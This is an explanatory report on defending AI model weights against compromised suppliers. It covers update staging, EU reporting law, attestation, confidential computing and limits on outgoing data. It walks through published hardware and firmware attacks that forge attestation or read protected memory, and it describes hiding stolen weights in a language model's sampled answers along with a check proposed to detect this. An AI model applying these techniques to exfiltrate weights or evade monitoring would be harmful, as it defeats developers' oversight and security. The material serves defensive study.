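A faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike shows how much staging can matter. On 19 July 2024 it crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, although CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. Many customers had chosen to run older versions of the company's program so that others would meet any problems first. That setting delayed new versions but not the small data files the program used to detect threats, and the fault was in one of those files. An AI developer that delays updates has to check that the delay applies to everything a supplier sends, including configuration files and lists of known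 threats.

Staging takes equipment as well as time, because the test machines need expensive accelerators that could otherwise be training models. A large training job usually needs the same software on every server, so the operator can't update a tenth of the machines in the middle of a run and has to test on a separate job or wait for a break. The delay also conflicts with expiring lists of the kind that Cappos and colleagues recommended. If the operator takes three weeks to test an update and the signed list expires after one, the servers will reject the list. Administrators may then be tempted to switch off the expiry check, which would make freeze attacks possible again. It is safer for the operator to check the supplier's list on the connected computer and then issue a new one for the isolated area, signed with the operator's own key and with a later expiry date.

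### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Customers can take these precautions alone, but they depend on suppliers to tell them when something has gone wrong. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes this a legal duty for most makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to report any flaw in its products that it knows attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the products' security. It must send a national response team and the EU agency ENISA an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users.

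The definition of a severe incident includes any that has put or could put malicious code into a product or a user's systems. A poisoned update therefore counts, as would an intrusion into a release pipeline that the company caught before publishing anything. The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market.

Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to check the outside components they use, list at least the main ones, distribute updates securely and provide free security patches, normally for at least five years. Where appropriate, security updates must install automatically by default, but users must be able to postpone them. The act also calls for manufacturers to separate security fixes from new features where technically feasible. Customers could then install a fix at once and delay the rest of the update.

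The act leaves out some suppliers that matter to AI developers. It covers online services mainly when they are part of a product, so a company that only runs models for others will usually fall under different EU rules. Volunteers who publish free software are mostly exempt, and the foundations that support such projects have lighter duties and cannot be fined. Manufacturers that break the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

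It is too early to say whether the act has made attacks through suppliers less common. By early December 2026 the reporting duty had applied for less than three months, and the security requirements that might prevent attacks would not apply for another year. Companies send their reports to the authorities in confidence, so outsiders can't easily tell who has complied. A rise in reported incidents over the next year would also be hard to interpret, because companies must now report incidents they could previously have kept private.

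## Hardware checks, confidential computing and limits on copying weights

Signature checks and waiting periods do little against a supplier that controls the machine itself, such as a server maker or a cloud host. Two other protections may still work against such a supplier. The developer can require proof from the hardware of what a machine is running before releasing the weights to it, and can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights.

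### How a server reports what it has started

In a measured boot, a server records a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it.

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program that the factory fixed in the chip. This program is the root of trust.
2. It reads the next stage, such as the startup firmware, and computes a fingerprint of it, called a hash.
3. It adds the hash to a protected register, and only then starts the next stage.
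4. Each stage does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system.
5. A remote party, such as the developer's key server, sends the machine a random number. A security chip signs this number together with the register's value, using a private key that should never leave the chip.
6. The remote party checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker, checks that the random number is its own, and compares the register's value with the one it expects.

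Attestation consists of the signed report and the check. Software can add to the register but can't overwrite it. If R is the current value, h the new hash and H the hash function, the chip replaces R with H(R, h), so the final value depends on every stage and on their order. Altered firmware can't conceal the change, because the previous stage recorded the firmware's hash before running it. The random number stops an attacker from replaying a report made before the machine was compromised.

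Measured boot gives the remote party a reason to refuse to send secrets to a machine running altered software, but it doesn't stop that software from running. It covers only what the machine loaded at startup, so the measurements don't change if an intruder later exploits a flaw in a genuine operating system.

The expected values used in attestation usually come from the supplier. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that, for NVIDIA's GPUs, the remote party reads the driver and firmware versions from the GPU's report, then requests the matching values from NVIDIA's own service. If an intruder had altered the firmware inside NVIDIA's release pipeline, the published values would probably match the altered version, and attestation would succeed.

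### Firmware resilience and Caliptra

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018) cover the firmware in all of a server's main components, including the BMC, disks, network cards and GPUs. They recommend that manufacturers build servers that accept firmware changes only through an update process that checks signatures, detect firmware or critical settings that have changed anyway, and restore a good copy. A root of trust has to support each of these functions, so that repair doesn't depend on the damaged firmware. A server built this way should have resisted iLOBleed, which survived because the infected BMC faked its own updates.

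The guidelines are voluntary, and a manufacturer's claim to follow them is weak evidence of how well it has done so. Ivanov found that Supermicro's board with a root of trust checked only the bootloader at startup. The board also let an administrator install older firmware.

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022. It measures the chip's firmware as the chip starts, then derives signing keys from those measurements and a secret in the chip. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key and can't sign a report as the approved version.

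Caliptra's circuit design and firmware are public, so outsiders can look for mistakes, which they can't fully do with NVIDIA's existing startup chain. But reading the design doesn't prove that a factory built it unchanged. If several chip makers adopt Caliptra, a flaw in it would also affect all of them.

It is hard to tell from public product information which AI servers contain Caliptra, so a buyer who wants it would have to ask the maker of each chip. Other hardware roots of trust are already in use. NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers have separate chips that check the firmware of the BMC and the host, and Google puts its own security chip, Titan, in its servers.

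### Keeping weights encrypted until attestation succeeds

On a rented machine, the operator's hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, can normally read everything in their memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. Intel calls its version TDX and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU, as Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe. A developer could use it as follows:

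1. The developer stores the weights on the operator's disks in encrypted form and keeps the key elsewhere.
2. The operator starts the virtual machine, and the processor measures its initial contents.
3. The virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and the GPUs and sends them to the developer's key server.
4. If the reports match what the developer expects, the key server sends the key over an encrypted connection.
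5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.

The operator handles the encrypted file throughout but should never see the key.

Protection differs between GPU generations. *C8s* (2026) states that the H100 encrypts its own memory in confidential mode, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that it encrypts neither its memory nor the direct links between GPUs, and that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted links on Blackwell's B200. Unencrypted GPU memory is less of a weakness than an unencrypted removable module, because it sits inside the GPU's package and is much harder to tap.

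The developer no longer has to trust the operator, but it still has to trust the chip makers, which certify the signing keys, write the firmware and publish the expected values. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) adds that attestation doesn't show where a machine is. According to *C8s*, the GPU's protection also depends on the processor's, because the processor anchors the GPU's attestation. Someone who breaks Intel's or AMD's protection can therefore access a model that runs on an NVIDIA chip.

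Asad and Grunseid tested confidential computing, which used to have a reputation for being slow, by comparing the same server with the protection on and off. The protection reduced throughput for answering users' requests by about 1–3% with a good configuration and 30–40% with a poor one. It reduced training throughput on eight GPUs by 10–13%, entirely because of encrypting traffic between the GPUs. That would extend a 100-day training run to 111–115 days. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They did not measure traffic between servers, which is heavy in large training runs, and they assumed the system was secure.

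### Devices inserted beside the memory

Processors that encrypt a server's memory use two shortcuts to avoid slowing the server down. They encrypt the same value at the same address the same way each time, and they don't check that the data they read back is the latest version. Since 2025, several teams have exploited these shortcuts with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

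Battering RAM, an attack from October 2025, works on DDR4, an older type of memory. The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts. When the attacker flips a switch, it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers took part, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes a related attack, WireTap, which only observed memory traffic, and gives a cost range of $50 to $1,000 for the two devices.

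In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended this to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They watched the memory while an Intel processor signed an attestation report. The signing code looks up table entries that depend on a secret number. Because equal values look equal even when encrypted, the researchers could recognise each entry as the processor fetched it. They recovered the secret number piece by piece and used it to derive a key at the root of the machine's attestation. They needed to observe only one signing operation, and Intel's system rated the machine as fully up to date.

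With that key, they could sign false reports for any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different machine as their own, which let them pass the checks while running GPU workloads with no protection. A key server that accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor would be vulnerable to the same attack. The thief could buy a second-hand server and tamper with it in private, without going near the developer's data centre.

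*DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, followed in September 2026. It compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from being written, the old line still reads as valid text. The researchers' interposer causes an error on the memory bus and suppresses the warning, so the memory module discards the write without the processor detecting it.

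On Intel's TDX, this let the researchers take control of the tables that decide which memory a virtual machine may use. They used it in two ways:

- They corrupted a victim machine's settings, with a 50% chance per attempt of switching on its debug mode. The hypervisor could then read the victim's memory in plain form, restore the settings and leave its attestation status unchanged.
- They gave a virtual machine of their own the measurements of a legitimate one. A developer's key server would accept its report and send it the key to the weights.

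The interposer's parts cost $159, not counting design work or assembly. Its designs are public, and it takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice, but this one runs at full speed. Intel's stronger integrity setting blocks the debug attack but not the forged measurements. The effect on AMD's processors is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

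None of these teams took a large model's weights. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted weights from patterns in encrypted memory. On a real server, an attacker might need to extract only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long, because the operator already has the encrypted file.

### Attacks that need no hardware

Other attacks use only the software and firmware that a host already controls. Every such attack in the table that was published in 2026 affects AMD's SEV-SNP.

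Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April, changes how the processor routes memory traffic during startup. It gave a malicious host full read and write access to protected memory and worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware. The same group then found another attack. In XCA's *Mior* (2026), the host diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the host controls. The security processor then operates as if it had set up the table that protects customers' memory, but the real table has not been set up.

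Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, targeted the secret behind AMD's attestation. AMD tied the signing key to the firmware version so that an attacker who compromises old firmware can't sign reports as new firmware. In simplified form, the chip hashes a secret seed 255 − v times to get the key material for version v. Anyone with the material for version 10 can hash it again to get the material for version 9, but can't reverse the hash to get the material for version 11.

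The scheme fails if someone learns the seed. The chip stores it in fuses, tiny links that a program can burn from 0 to 1 but never back. Firmware can't read these fuses once the chip has started, but Shen and Qin found that on Milan, AMD's server generation from 2021, it could still burn them. They burned one bit, restarted the machine and checked whether the signing key had changed. If it had, the bit had been 0; otherwise it was already 1. Recovering all 256 bits this way takes 256 restarts, or about 21 hours assuming five minutes each.

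To run their own code on the security processor, the researchers first loaded old firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They installed it through the board's BMC, so an intruder who controls a BMC could begin the same way. AMD answered that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is a weak answer because versioned keys are meant to keep attestation reliable even when old firmware has known flaws. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors.

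The 2021 flaw also matters to customers who don't use confidential computing. It lies in code that AMD can't change after manufacture. Someone with access to a server before delivery could plant code in its startup chip. That code would pass the board maker's lock, and the machine would start normally. AMD recommends protecting the chip, which a customer can do by rewriting it with an official image.

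| Attack | What the attacker needs | Which guarantee broke | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Interposer under €50, DDR4 server | Integrity and confidentiality of memory on Intel SGX and AMD | Physical attacks lie outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Equipment under $1,000, DDR5 server | Confidentiality of memory, then Intel attestation; keys also taken from an AMD virtual machine | Outside the threat model |
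| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the host | Integrity of programs on AMD | Microcode updates |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the host and its startup firmware | Confidentiality, integrity and attestation on AMD | Firmware updates |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | Control of the host and its startup firmware | Attestation on AMD Milan | No action |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Interposer with $159 of parts, control of the host | Freshness of memory, then confidentiality and attestation on Intel | Outside the threat model |
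| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the host and its startup firmware | Confidentiality, integrity and attestation on AMD | Firmware updates |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the host | Confidentiality on AMD | Microcode and firmware updates |

StackWarp shifts just one pointer inside a protected machine, and its results include recovering a private key from a single faulty signature, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). *SKYFALL* describes reading a protected machine's leftover data from the processor's cache.

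Updates for these flaws take time to reach customers. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD's own fixes for Mior and Skyfall date from 12 August 2026, but that AMD planned to give server makers the remaining firmware in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. The makers then have to build their own updates. Attestation lets a developer refuse to send keys to a machine whose attestation report shows old firmware, provided the flaw doesn't let the host forge the report.

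### Are physical attacks out of scope?

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position on DDRop. Both companies' technical papers had already assumed that a data centre's operator keeps the machines physically safe. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

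But the excluded attackers are the ones that matter to a developer worried about suppliers. Confidential computing is sold as protection from the cloud operator, who has the software control and physical access that DDRop requires. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, contractors, tampering in transit and governments that compel access as ways to install the device. Researchers who build on the technology often exclude the same attackers. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about AI models with attested hardware, excludes attacks that use memory interposers or swapped GPUs.

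A technician acting alone would have a harder time than an operator, because DDRop also requires control of the host's software. An outside contractor would need an accomplice or a login to the BMC. An escort who knew what a memory slot should look like might spot an added board, but would probably miss one built into a replacement module.

If the firmware is current, confidential computing is useful against other tenants and against a remote intruder who takes over a hypervisor. Against a host or hardware supplier that wants the weights, it mostly just makes theft harder, so the developer also needs locked racks, inspections and control over who replaces parts. Chuang and colleagues suggest that key servers accept only listed processors known to be in safe places. A thief would then have to tamper with one of the developer's own machines, because the key servers would reject a key taken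 from a second-hand machine.

### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data doesn't require the developer to recognise malicious code or a stolen login. It restricts how many bytes can leave the machines that hold the weights, whoever sends them. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes up 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. The time to copy it is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

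- At 1 megabyte per second, 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ is a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.
- At 100 megabytes per second, 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ is 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

A limit on transfer speed only gives someone more time to notice the copying. A cap on the total data transferred is stronger. If no more than 10 gigabytes a month can leave without an explanation, copying a terabyte of weights takes 100 months, which is longer than most models stay valuable.

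The bandwidth limit has to run on equipment that the compromised supplier neither made nor operates, or an intruder at the supplier could switch it off. It doesn't help if a cloud operator already holds the encrypted weights, because an attacker then only has to get the key out. It also can't stop a technician from walking out with a disk. If the limit is on independent equipment and neither exception applies, an attacker using a poisoned library or a hijacked support account has to send the weights over the same slow connection as anyone else.

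RAND points out that most work with weights doesn't require reading the whole file. A developer can give staff and programs an interface that runs the model and returns its answers but doesn't let them copy the weights. The limit on copying then applies to far fewer machines, and fewer suppliers have code on those machines.

### Compression, partial theft and serving sites

A thief can shrink the weights before sending them. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of a full byte usually reduces a model's ability only slightly.

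| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 100 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion parameters at 2 bytes each | 2 TB | 23 days | 5.6 hours |
| The same at 1 byte each | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours |
| The same at half a byte each | 500 GB | 5.8 days | 1.4 hours |
| Adapters for a smaller public model | 0.5 GB | 8 minutes | 5 seconds |

A developer should therefore set the limit by the smallest useful copy of the model, not by the file on its own disks.

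Part of a model can be worth stealing too. A copy with some layers missing would work badly, but a thief with computing power could train replacements, probably for far less than the cost of training the whole model. Someone who already has an earlier version might need only the changes. Algorithmic secrets, such as a new training method, are smaller still and can be described in an email.

Training clusters take in a lot of data and send out little, so a tight limit on outbound data suits them. Serving sites need a looser one because they send answers to users all day. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At roughly six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, or about 7 megabytes per second. A terabyte of weights is the same size as less than two days of that text. The volume is surely larger now, and images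 and audio take up much more space than words.

An attacker who replaced all the answers with stolen data would be noticed at once. But if the weights made up only 1% of the traffic, the terabyte would take about 167 days to send out. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt suggested compressing the genuine text as far as possible so that the site's upload limit can be lower.

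Attackers can also hide stolen data in a model's answers. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and an intruder who controls the choice can encode data in it while the text still reads normally. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Roy Rinberg and colleagues proposed a check in which a trusted machine repeats some of the calculations with the same random numbers and looks for words the model should not have chosen. They estimated that, for a 30-billion-parameter model, the check would slow theft by a factor of more than 200, turning the two days in the example above into more than a year. Small rounding differences between chips still leave some room to hide data. The check also needs extra computing power and a trusted machine with its own copy of the weights, and that machine could be compromised through its own suppliers.

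### Which developers use these measures

Anthropic has been the most specific about outgoing data. When it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the environments that hold its weights, which are large enough that such a limit would slow a theft. It did not publish the limits. Its description would fit a limit of 1 megabyte per second, at which a thief would need days to copy the weights, or a limit of 100 megabytes per second, at which a thief would need only hours.

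In a May 2024 post, OpenAI called for accelerators that keep weights encrypted until an authorised GPU has proved its identity. It described this as technology the industry needed to develop, so the post isn't evidence that OpenAI's own models run this way. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design study of confidential computing for AI models, which also doesn't establish how Anthropic serves Claude.

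Outside testing has so far concentrated on systems that protect users' data from the company running the model. Apple lets researchers inspect the software of its Private Cloud Compute servers, which a user's device checks by attestation before sending a request. Google had the security company NCC Group review Private AI Compute, a similar system introduced in 2025. The reviewers found several flaws, including a timing leak that could help identify a user in some conditions. These reviews are useful evidence about attestation, but they mainly examined whether the company could see a user's request, not whether a supplier could take the weights.

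No developer appears to have published an outside test of its limits on copying weights. Such a test would be fairly easy to arrange. The developer could create a file of random numbers as large as the model's weights, give a hired team control of one supplier's account or one server, and measure how much of the file the team copies out before anyone stops it.
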